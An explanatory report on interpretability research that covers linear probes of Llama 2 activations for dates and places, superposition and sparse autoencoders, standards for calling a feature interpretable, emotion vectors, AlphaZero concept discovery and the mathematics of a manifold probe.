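# Interpretable feature sets in language models: judging whether a probed structure matches a human concept

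## Activations, probes and concept values

Interpretability research examines a neural network's inner workings, as well as its answers, to find out what the network has learned. In language models, much of this work involves finding a pattern in the numbers the model computes and deciding what the pattern stands for, such as the year a song came out, the position of a city on the map, or the day of the week. An interpretable feature set is a group of such patterns that a method returns together and that people can describe in ordinary words. A pattern can be real even if its description is wrong, so the description needs its own evidence.

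### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7b, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. That vector is the token's activation at that layer.

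The usual picture of how layers work together comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so the activation after layer 16 is the token's starting vector plus everything the first sixteen layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token's stream to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately and whose units are the model's neurons. Because attention copies information between tokens, the activation at the last token of "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" can hold information about the whole title and the band.

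None of the 4,096 positions in the vector is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire space, adjust every layer's weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore little reason to expect the 1,307th number to mean anything alone, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed ways of weighting all the numbers at once. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the idea its current form, the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction, the activation's extent along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. They regard it as a useful approximation that fails for some concepts.

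### Reading a year with a linear probe

A probe is a simple model that predicts a fact about an input from the language model's activation. To build one for the release years of songs, an analyst collects songs whose years are known, runs each title through the language model, saves the activation at the last token, and fits the probe to predict the year from that activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the intercept.

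Suppose activations had only two numbers, and "Bohemian Rhapsody" produced the activation (2, 1). With weights (10, 5) and an intercept of 1950, the prediction is

10 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 1950 = 1975,

which is the right year. The activation (3, −1) sits elsewhere in the plane and gives 1975 as well, since 30 − 5 + 1950 is the same number. The step between the two activations, (1, −2), runs at right angles to the weights and has no effect on the prediction. A probe on Llama 2-7b reads one direction out of 4,096 dimensions, and an activation can change a great deal in the others while the predicted year stays put.

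Fitting means choosing the weights and intercept that minimize the sum of squared errors over all the songs. A model with thousands of weights easily overfits, and this is commonly remedied with ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

The standard score for such a probe is R². If a probe predicts 1962, 1970 and 1978 for songs from 1960, 1970 and 1980, its errors are 2, 0 and 2 years, and their squares sum to 8. Guessing the average year, 1970, for every song would give errors of 10, 0 and 10 years, with squares that sum to 200. R² is one minus the ratio of the first sum to the second, which here is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. R² has no lower limit, and a probe that predicted these years in reverse order (1980, 1970 and 1960) would score −3.

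R² is informative only on songs that were not used to fit the probe, so analysts hold some songs out and compute it on those. With 3,000 songs and more than 4,000 adjustable weights, a probe without a penalty can nearly always reproduce every year exactly, even if the years were assigned at random.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) made release years a standard test case with *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict text develops something like an internal map and timeline. They built six datasets of names with known positions or dates, and fitted ridge probes at every layer of the Llama 2 models and of Pythia, an older family of smaller models. The held-out R² values below are from 60% of the way through the smallest and largest Llama 2 models.

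| Dataset | Entries | Known value | R², 7b | R², 70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
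| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020 and come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped works with fewer than 5,000 page views over three years because these might not appear in a model's training data. They put the creator's name before each title because many titles are generic ("Stephen King's It"). They also kept all of a creator's works on the same side of the split between fitting and testing. Otherwise a probe could learn to recognise the Beatles from the songs used for fitting and predict the mid-1960s for the songs used for testing.

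An R² of 0.788 means that the typical error is a little under half the standard deviation of the release dates, and at 0.885 it is about a third. These predictions are good but far from exact. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the release date before giving the title made almost no difference to accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the title lowered it. Nonlinear probes, which can pick up more complicated patterns, did no better on the songs, films and books (0.746 for the 7b model and 0.884 for the 70b), so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the information is available linearly.

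Interpreting the result is harder, and the paper itself raises the main difficulty. Suppose the model didn't represent latitude, but only had a separate direction for each country that marks a place as French, Egyptian and so on. A probe could still produce reasonable latitudes by putting a weight of 46 on the French direction and 27 on the Egyptian one. The map would then be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates the analyst supplied. The same could happen with dates if the model had directions for decades, or for anything else that correlates with dates. Disco, for example, belongs mostly to the 1970s, so a probe can gain a good deal of accuracy from a direction for disco.

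To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries or decades out of the fitting and checked the predictions for the missing block. They measured the error for each entry as the share of entries whose predictions fell closer to its true position than its own prediction did, so chance is 0.5. For places in the world, leaving out the country raised the error in the 7b model from 0.071 to 0.170. The probe tended to place the missing country on the correct side of the others but in the wrong spot. For songs, films and books, leaving out the decade raised the error only from 0.147 to 0.158. Country or decade markers alone would not produce these results. But Gurnee and Tegmark called the evidence weak, since a finer set of markers that cut across decade boundaries could produce the same numbers. Release dates also carried over less well from one medium to another. When all the books or all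 the films were left out of the fitting, the error rose from 0.224 to 0.305.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *muddles about models* that he had little doubt about the results but disagreed sharply with the argument, because a correlation with space or time is not a genuine representation of either. The two sides disagree less than this suggests. A probe's R² alone cannot show whether a model has such a representation, and Gurnee and Tegmark had already written that a model does not necessarily use a year that a probe can read. They had added some interventions on single neurons for that reason.

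### Many concepts in one vector, and concepts that curve

An activation represents more than a song's release year. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model adds the representations of many concepts together in one vector. In the two-number example, suppose that being a rock song adds (1, −2) to the activation. The probe still predicts 1975, because that change is perpendicular to its weights. If rock adds (1, −1.8) instead, the activation becomes (3, −0.8) and the prediction moves to 1976. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this disturbance interference. Using small networks and artificial data, the paper shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference, and that the benefit outweighs the interference when few features are active at a time.

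Researchers disagree about how far superposition describes large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the muddled neurons of the image network that helped popularise the idea. Both claims are about neurons, whereas the year probes read the residual stream. Even Linsefors (2026), who is sceptical about neurons in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this sort of compression in the residual stream.

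The activations for a concept with many values need not lie along a straight line. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) treats a concept as a set of values with a real-world meaning and asks what shape the activations trace as the value changes, ignoring everything else in the vector. This shape is called a representation manifold. Years form a curve, a cycle such as the days of the week forms a loop, and places form a sheet, and any of these may bend through many dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements of ages, temperatures, weekdays and colours in Llama 3.1-8B, though they admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

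Because the curve bends, a linear probe can read more than the year itself. Suppose each year contributes two numbers to the activation: its signed distance from 1985, scaled so that 1950 is −1 and 2020 is 1, and the square of that distance. The years then trace a parabola from (−1, 1) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). A linear probe can recover the year from the first number, and a quantity that is high at both ends of the period and low in the middle from the second. Both are features in Modell's sense: functions of the year that a probe can read from the activation. The word "feature" has no settled definition. Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures in the activations that also have a causal effect on the model's behaviour, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any.

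Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without using any known years. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active units small. Each unit, or latent, has a direction and a record of the texts on which it is active, but training does not assign it a meaning. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents tend to divide up the manifold of a curved concept. Each responds to a range of values, and these ranges overlap considerably. Someone who inspects only one of these latents may see no meaning in it, or a spurious one.

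### Concept values and labels

Machine learning researchers use the word "label" for two things. Gurnee and Tegmark fit their probes to a "target label", which is the known date or position of each entry. Interpretability researchers also label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and writing a description, such as "references to the 1980s". To avoid confusion, this report calls the first a "concept value".

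The concept value for "Bohemian Rhapsody" is 1975 whether or not anyone runs the model. If that value is wrong, a discography will show the error. The value also depends on the analyst's choice to ask about the first release rather than the recording session or the year the song was most popular. A probe fitted to release years can only return functions of release years, and Barez and colleagues stress that a model may well have concepts that people have no word for, which no list of familiar values would reveal.

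A label in the second sense is a sentence, written at the end by a person or another language model, about what a feature stands for. It plays no part in the fitting, so it does not affect R². The U-shaped feature from the parabola would get the same score whether the analyst called it "distance from the mid-eighties", "very old or very new" or "works with an unusual style", although these labels imply different values for a song from 1940 or an eccentric record from 1985. Researchers can score labels, but they need data beyond the probe's own fit to do so.

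The gap is hard to see when a probe targets the year directly, because the analyst chose and named the quantity in advance. It becomes clearer when the method determines the quantities. Modell took 29,503 of the same songs, films and books, used half for fitting and half for testing, and applied a Manifold Probe, which learns the features along with the weights, to the activations at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b. The first five features are functions of the release year, each with its own held-out R². The first is very close to the year itself. The others rise and fall between 1950 and 2020, and the method doesn't name them. This raises the question of what would justify assigning meanings to these five features.

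## Deciding what would count as interpretable

Researchers use "interpretable" for several properties. A feature can have one without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Suppose a probe returns a feature that is high for most songs from the 1970s and low for most other songs, and an analyst labels it "from the seventies". The analyst might mean only that the feature is a function of the release year. Or the analyst might mean that the label predicts when the feature is high, that the feature matches what people mean by "from the seventies", or that the model uses the feature when it answers questions about dates.

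### What the word can mean

Modell's definition is the least demanding, since it counts any function of the concept values that a probe can read from the activations as a feature. The seventies feature qualifies, and so would a feature that peaks at a dozen scattered years, even if nobody could say what those years have in common. A proposed feature fails if its R² on held-out songs is zero or less.

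Researchers working on sparse autoencoders usually test whether a short description predicts when a latent is active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) summarises the procedure, in which a language model writes a label for the latent and then uses it to predict how active the latent is on other texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the latent's interpretability score. The feature with a dozen scattered peaks would score badly, since only a list of years would describe it. The seventies feature would score well, but it might score nearly as well with the label "disco", since an ordinary collection contains few songs that fit one label but not the other.

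There are two formal accounts of when a label means the same thing to the user as it does in the model. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a function interpretable to a user if the user, given the input in human terms, always reaches the same answer as the function does when its output is translated into human terms. In their example, a function receives two yes-or-no numbers about an object, which the analyst names "one" and "red", and returns a number that the analyst names "even". For an object that is neither a one nor red, the function returns 1, which translates as "even". A user who hears "not a one, not red" also concludes "even", so the two answers agree for this object.

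The names matter because a translation can be wrong. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of symbols together with exactly the objects to which they all apply. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not. Someone who had seen only red 1s could not tell the two translations apart. The seventies feature has the same problem if all the test songs from the 1970s are disco and none of the others are.

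On this definition any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable user, so the useful questions are for whom it is interpretable and on how many inputs. Nobody can check every input, since even a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore want to check agreement on a small set of concepts that contain all the information relevant to the task.

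*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, goes further. It starts from three premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user. The concepts must determine the output, so that if a model classifies something as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background does not change the answer. And the user must be able to follow how the concepts combine, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

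Their test for agreement compares changes in scores, because a score of 1.3 for the size of an apple means nothing alone. If someone enlarges the apple and the user's score for "size" goes up, the model's score must also go up, by any amount. If it doesn't, the feature doesn't match what the user means by "size". The U-shaped feature from the parabola, which is high for both very old and very new works, fails under the label "year" because moving from 1960 to 1970 lowers it, but it passes under the label "distance from 1985". The seventies feature fails if it really tracks disco, because it would give the same score to orchestral recordings from 1975 and 1995, although the first is more "from the seventies". The test is harder to run on songs than on pictures of apples. An analyst can enlarge the apple and leave the rest of the picture alone, but can't change when a song was made without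 choosing a different song.

Even if the seventies feature passes all of these tests and agrees with users about every song, the model might never use it. Barez and colleagues would then not call it a feature, because it has no effect on what the model does. If changing the feature didn't change the model's answers about release dates, the claim would fail. Even if the answers did change, the feature might not be the model's only representation of the seventies. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, while other structures involved in refusal may remain unidentified.

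A structure can have a reliable effect and no good description, so the causal standard is not simply the strictest of the four. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description", but they then use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts. By these definitions, a causally important structure that nobody can describe is a concept, but it is doubtful whether it is a feature.

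One company tries to avoid the problem by agreeing on the concepts before training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compiled a library of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a model, Steerling-8B, to compute its output partly through them. This design guarantees a link between the concepts and the output, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on what the concepts mean, because an automatic annotator assigns the labels and a separate, unlabeled channel carries whatever the library leaves out.

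### Where concept values come from

All these standards assume that someone can say what the right value is. This is easy for years and coordinates but less simple for colour. Modell offers two ways to arrange colour values, a cylinder and a cube. On the cylinder, hue runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, whereas the cube has three straight axes. Both describe the same colours, but an analyst who starts with the cylinder has built a loop into the concept before looking at any activations.

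Emotions have no agreed values, so a probe needs a psychological model to supply them. The most common model uses two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* that in the original theory these dimensions describe "core affect" rather than define emotions. Core affect is a background state that becomes an emotion when a person attributes it to a cause and applies a category from their culture. For example, a pleasant, excited state becomes surprise or excitement when the person attributes it to an unexpected gift. On this theory, valence and arousal scores alone do not give a value for "joy".

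Studies from 2026 get their concept values from different sources. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used 171 emotion words. For each word, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who feels that emotion. A story's concept value is therefore the emotion word in its instruction. The researchers checked these values by reading ten stories for each of thirty emotions. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

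Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors with human ratings of valence and arousal only afterwards. For the 45 emotions that had such ratings, the vectors' main direction of variation correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. They call this a sanity check and do not find the result surprising, since they expect a much simpler model of word meanings to give a similar one.

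Sun and colleagues used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had sorted into 27 emotions and a neutral class, and asked Llama 3.1-8B to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion's name. They then fitted directions in the emotion vectors to these ratings. The correlations were 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. With human ratings instead, the correlation for arousal rose to 0.95.

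The method is designed to fit 27 names well, so testing the directions on other words is more informative. On 44,728 English words with human ratings, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues attribute the low arousal figure to missing context, since it is hard to tell how exciting a word is on its own. This is plausible, and earlier research on human ratings supports it, but a direction that had picked up something peculiar to the 27 names would also produce a low correlation. They accept that the geometry alone does not show that the directions correspond to human valence and arousal, so they also run steering experiments.

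Researchers also disagree about the shape the emotions form. Sun and colleagues found a rough circle, as in a psychological model from 1980. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also used GoEmotions, mainly with the models Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, but found a V, with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. To support this, they cite more recent psychology research, according to which strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones.

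Both groups present their shape as parallel to human emotion. Psychologists have described emotions with both a circle and a V, so either result would have counted as a match, and it is not obvious which layout would have counted as a failure. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because the methods differ. Sun and colleagues subtract the neutral class from every emotion, so neutral is not one of their points. Choi and Weber keep only the comments that the model classified correctly, which were about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. Choi and Weber also ran a test that could fail, comparing each layer's layout with human ratings of 17 emotions. The match was no better than chance in 6 of Gemma's 42 layers and 15 of Mistral's 32.

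A different theory of emotion would give different concept values. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues use cognitive appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how a person evaluates a situation, such as who they think is to blame. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes that neuroscientists find variable neural signatures for the same human emotion, so the consistent, discrete representations in Claude may be a difference from people. Finding one clean direction for anger therefore fits one theory's predictions but not another's. Unlike a wrong release year, which is an error in the dataset, a wrong arousal value might instead come from an error in the theory of arousal, and an analyst can't use R² to distinguish the two.

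### Whether a describable feature is a concept

Even if everyone agrees on the values and the label, the claim that the model has the human concept may be too strong. Ronge and colleagues separate these questions by using "feature" for a unit of a sparse autoencoder and then asking how such a unit relates to the concepts people use. They adopt two conditions from Freiesleben as a working hypothesis. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and if changing that part changes the role the concept plays in the output. For example, a unit represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before.

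A label from a sparse autoencoder addresses only the first condition, because the labelling model is given the texts on which the latent is active but not what the latent does. Ronge and colleagues also worry about whole sets of latents, because the analyst fixes the size of the dictionary in advance and no rule keeps latents from resembling each other. Two latents can each have a good description even though nobody can say how they differ. People who have the concepts of coffee and tea can usually tell them apart. They also do not confuse coffee with coffins, which the latent in the paper's title fails to distinguish.

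A feature may be active in all the right places because of the words that tend to appear there. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises this possibility about the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues. Sofroniew and colleagues told Claude not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms in the stories, which should have made the vectors represent the emotion and not the word. But a story about a desperate man can leave out "desperate" and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left, and these words often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text.

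The replication used static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors were enough to decode emotions, including on new topics. When the researchers removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym, the score fell by only about one point. They conclude that such tests do not show that a model represents emotion concepts in any stronger sense than a dictionary does. However, they tested the protocol on other texts because Anthropic has not released the original stories.

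Sofroniew and colleagues also report evidence that is harder to explain this way. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, and only the dose changes, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers at the dangerous dose. The two prompts differ by one digit, so the averages of their word vectors would differ little. This suggests that the model combines the number with its context rather than only looking up emotional words, although the prompts are few and the researchers wrote them for this purpose. The result doesn't show that the model has the human concept of terror, which people also apply to themselves and argue about.

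### Features that no existing word fits

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) doubt the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that the right label already exists for the analyst to find. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to coincide. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked the positive or negative tone of film reviews fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, to remind readers that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. The familiar word makes it easier for researchers to see what they hoped to find. By the same reasoning, the seventies feature should have its own name until someone has determined whether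 it responds to the decade or to disco.

A new word can also be a tool for working with a model. Hewitt and colleagues trained new word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a model's input, and left the rest of the model unchanged. One new word made the model follow length constraints, another made its answers more varied, and a third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer. As in ordinary language, a new word succeeds only if people use it and it is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

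Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words, though they agree that a longer description in existing words would often do. They compare relying on such descriptions to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. While others expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve, they argue that systems that surpass people will widen it. Both are reasonable arguments for new words, but people's use of a word is weak evidence that it is accurate. Researchers could find a name convenient for years while the unit behind it responded to two unrelated things.

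Researchers can use chess to test a concept without naming it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many correspondences between its activations and concepts that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they test whether another player can learn it and use it to solve a task.

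AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected, and searched for a vector with few non-zero entries that matched the activations along the preferred line better than those along the rejected lines at every step. Each vector was a candidate concept. For each candidate, they collected positions that exemplified it and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which before training chose the full program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They compared the results with those of training the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and this comparison removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

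Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each received three or four unlabeled concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

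| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four participants went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since these results imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain probably still holds with the larger error, but it comes from four people, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

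A bigger problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the student network, had no comparison group to show how much they would have improved by studying random positions. They may have learned only to look for the strange, quiet moves that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for unusual ideas. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. In the earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues note that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another, which counted as wrong.

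A grandmaster may have learned one of the concepts even though Schut and colleagues could not describe it precisely. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible later. In another, White prepares to push a pawn that shelters White's own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but they doubt that this captures it and say it isn't clear what the puzzles have in common. Such a vague description would poorly predict which positions belong to the concept, so the concept would fail the usual test for a latent even if the grandmaster had learned it.

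Their test works because answers can be checked against AlphaZero's moves, which do not depend on anyone's label. An analyst could do something similar for a feature of songs by showing people examples with high and low values, withholding the label, and asking them to sort new songs. If they succeeded, they would have learned something about the feature, even if they could not agree on what to call it.

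## Fitting a probe that learns its own features

The raw release year is a sensible target for a probe if the model arranges the years roughly along a line. If they lie on some other shape, a probe for the raw year can miss much of what the activations contain.

### Why the raw value can be the wrong target

Suppose a model places the twelve hours evenly around a circle, so that each activation consists of two numbers, the cosine and the sine of the hour's angle. Every hour has its own point, but the best linear probe for the hour number has an R² of only about 0.63. A linear probe measures how far a point lies along one straight direction, while the hour number drops from 12 to 1 between two neighbouring points. The best linear probe therefore predicts 7.5 for twelve o'clock, 5.5 for one o'clock and 2.8 for both three and four. A linear probe for the cosine or the sine of the angle has an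 R² of 1. An analyst who tried only the hour number would wrongly conclude that the model represents the hour only roughly.

A linear probe can read the hour number more accurately if the circle bends into more dimensions. For example, R² would rise to 0.79 if the activations also contained the cosine and sine of twice the angle. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, by Yocum, Allen and colleagues, proves that, in general, the shape of a concept in activation space fully determines which functions of the concept a linear probe can read.

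In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) suggest why a model might bend its curves this way. Much of the computation between layers is linear, so it helps if the functions a later layer needs are already linear in the activation. A simple arc is enough for reading the year itself, but in their construction, a curve that winds through p + 2 dimensions makes every polynomial of the year up to degree p linearly readable. They offer this explanation as a working hypothesis about language models.

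An analyst can test for functions of a value other than the value itself by listing them in advance. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, did this for two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models. They fitted six named shapes to the activations, including a line, a circle and a helix whose radius changes with the value, and accepted the best one only if it beat a cubic polynomial by a set margin. This makes the comparison between shapes explicit, but they acknowledge that it cannot discover a shape not on the list.

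Another option is to assume no shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes probes that predict the number of characters in a line of text, treating each of 150 counts as a separate class with its own weights. Six dimensions captured 82% of the variation among the 150 sets of weights, so the weights had a much simpler structure than the probes' design required. But this kind of classifier ignores the order of the counts, treating 40 and 41 as no more alike than 40 and 140, and the analyst still has to work out which functions the six dimensions correspond to. Modell's Manifold Probe (May 2026) learns the functions directly, assuming that they change smoothly with the value.

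### The additive model

The method starts from an assumption about how an activation is put together:

x = φ(z) + η(ξ).

Here x is the activation, z is the concept value, such as the release year, and ξ is everything else about the input. The function φ gives the year's contribution to the activation, and η gives the contribution of everything else. This is the superposition hypothesis with one concept singled out. The model also assumes that z and ξ are independent, which would mean that a work's release year gives no information about its other properties.

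As the year changes, φ(z) traces the representation manifold. Modell writes it as a sum of directions multiplied by features:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

Each u is a fixed direction in activation space, and each f is a function that assigns a number to every year. In the parabola from the first section, u₁ points along the first coordinate and u₂ along the second. The feature f₁ is the year and f₂ is the squared distance from 1985, both shifted and rescaled. A straight timeline would need only f₁. The number of features, d, is therefore the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which can be much larger than the one needed to specify a year.

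### Searching for the feature and the weights together

An ordinary probe has a fixed target and looks for weights. The Manifold Probe looks for a function f and weights w at the same time, so as to minimise the average of

(f(z) − w·x − b)²,

where w·x is the weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and b is the intercept. Without further conditions the search has a useless solution, in which f is zero for every year, the weights are zero and the error is zero too. Modell therefore requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the works. With the variance fixed, the average squared error equals 1 − R², so the search finds the function of the year that a linear probe can read best.

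To find a second feature, the method repeats the search but requires the new function to be uncorrelated with the first, since otherwise it would find the same function again. Each later function must be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Modell proves that if the additive model holds, the features found this way span the same space of functions as the true features, though the individual functions may differ.

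The search can alternate between the two unknowns, the function and the weights. Each round fits the weights that best predict the current function from the activations, then takes the probe's average reading for each year, rescaled to unit variance, as the next function. On the clock face, starting with the hour number itself gives an R² of 0.63. The resulting readings form a smooth wave around the dial, falling from 7.5 at twelve o'clock to 2.8 at three and four, rising to 10.2 at nine and ten, and then falling again. Because this wave is a combination of the cosine and the sine, the next round predicts it with an R² of 1. The second feature is the same wave shifted by three hours, and there is no third because the circle has only two dimensions.

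Real activations are noisy, and a function that could take any value in any year would partly fit the noise. Modell builds each function from splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces, and adds a penalty on functions that wiggle. A ridge penalty on the weights limits overfitting on the other side. Let each row of the matrix H hold the values of the spline pieces for one work, and each row of X hold that work's activation, with the column averages subtracted in both. A list of coefficients β then defines a feature Hβ, and the task is to minimise

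‖Hβ − Xw‖² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f βᵀSβ.

The first term is the squared error, the second is the ridge penalty, and the third measures how much the function wiggles. The two λs set the strength of the penalties. For any given β, the best w has the standard ridge formula. Substituting it leaves a problem in β alone, whose solutions satisfy the generalised eigenvalue equation

Mβ = νΣβ, with M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S and A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ.

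The matrix A turns any target into the ridge probe's predictions of it, so I − A gives the probe's error. M therefore adds up the prediction error, the ridge penalty and the wiggliness, while Σ = HᵀH/n, for n works, measures the variance of the feature. The solution with the smallest eigenvalue ν is the first feature, the next smallest gives the second, and so on. Modell shows that the alternating procedure reaches the same answer under mild conditions. The alternating procedure also allows the strength of both penalties to be reset in each round with standard statistical criteria.

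This gives the features and the weights w used to compute them. To estimate the curve, a second regression predicts the activation from each feature. Its coefficients are the directions u, and putting them into the sum above gives an estimate of φ(z) for any year. The vectors w and u usually differ because w has to avoid directions in which other concepts cause a lot of variation, whereas u gives the average change in the activation as the feature increases. Modell later adds points from the estimated curve to activations to see whether the model's answers about dates change.

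### The fit to Llama 2-7b

Modell fitted the probe to 17,381 of the US places that Gurnee and Tegmark had assembled, as well as to the 29,503 songs, films and books, again using half for fitting and half for testing. The concept value for a place is its latitude and longitude together, so each feature is a function of position on the map.

The held-out R² of the features increased through the first half of the model's 32 layers and then levelled off, as it had for the linear probes of Gurnee and Tegmark. In every layer, the best feature of time was very close to the year itself, and its R² was almost the same as that of a ridge probe fitted directly to the year. This supports choosing the raw year as a target, because the search could have found any smooth function of the year, and the clock face shows that a different result was possible.

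The probe can nonetheless read more than the year. At layer 16, the five features have held-out R² values of 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34 after a Varimax rotation, which mixes them without changing the space they span. The rotation barely changes their total, which is about 1.97. If the unrotated year feature scores about 0.79, as Gurnee and Tegmark's direct probe did a few layers later, the other four must average about 0.3, which is much lower than the year's score but far from negligible.

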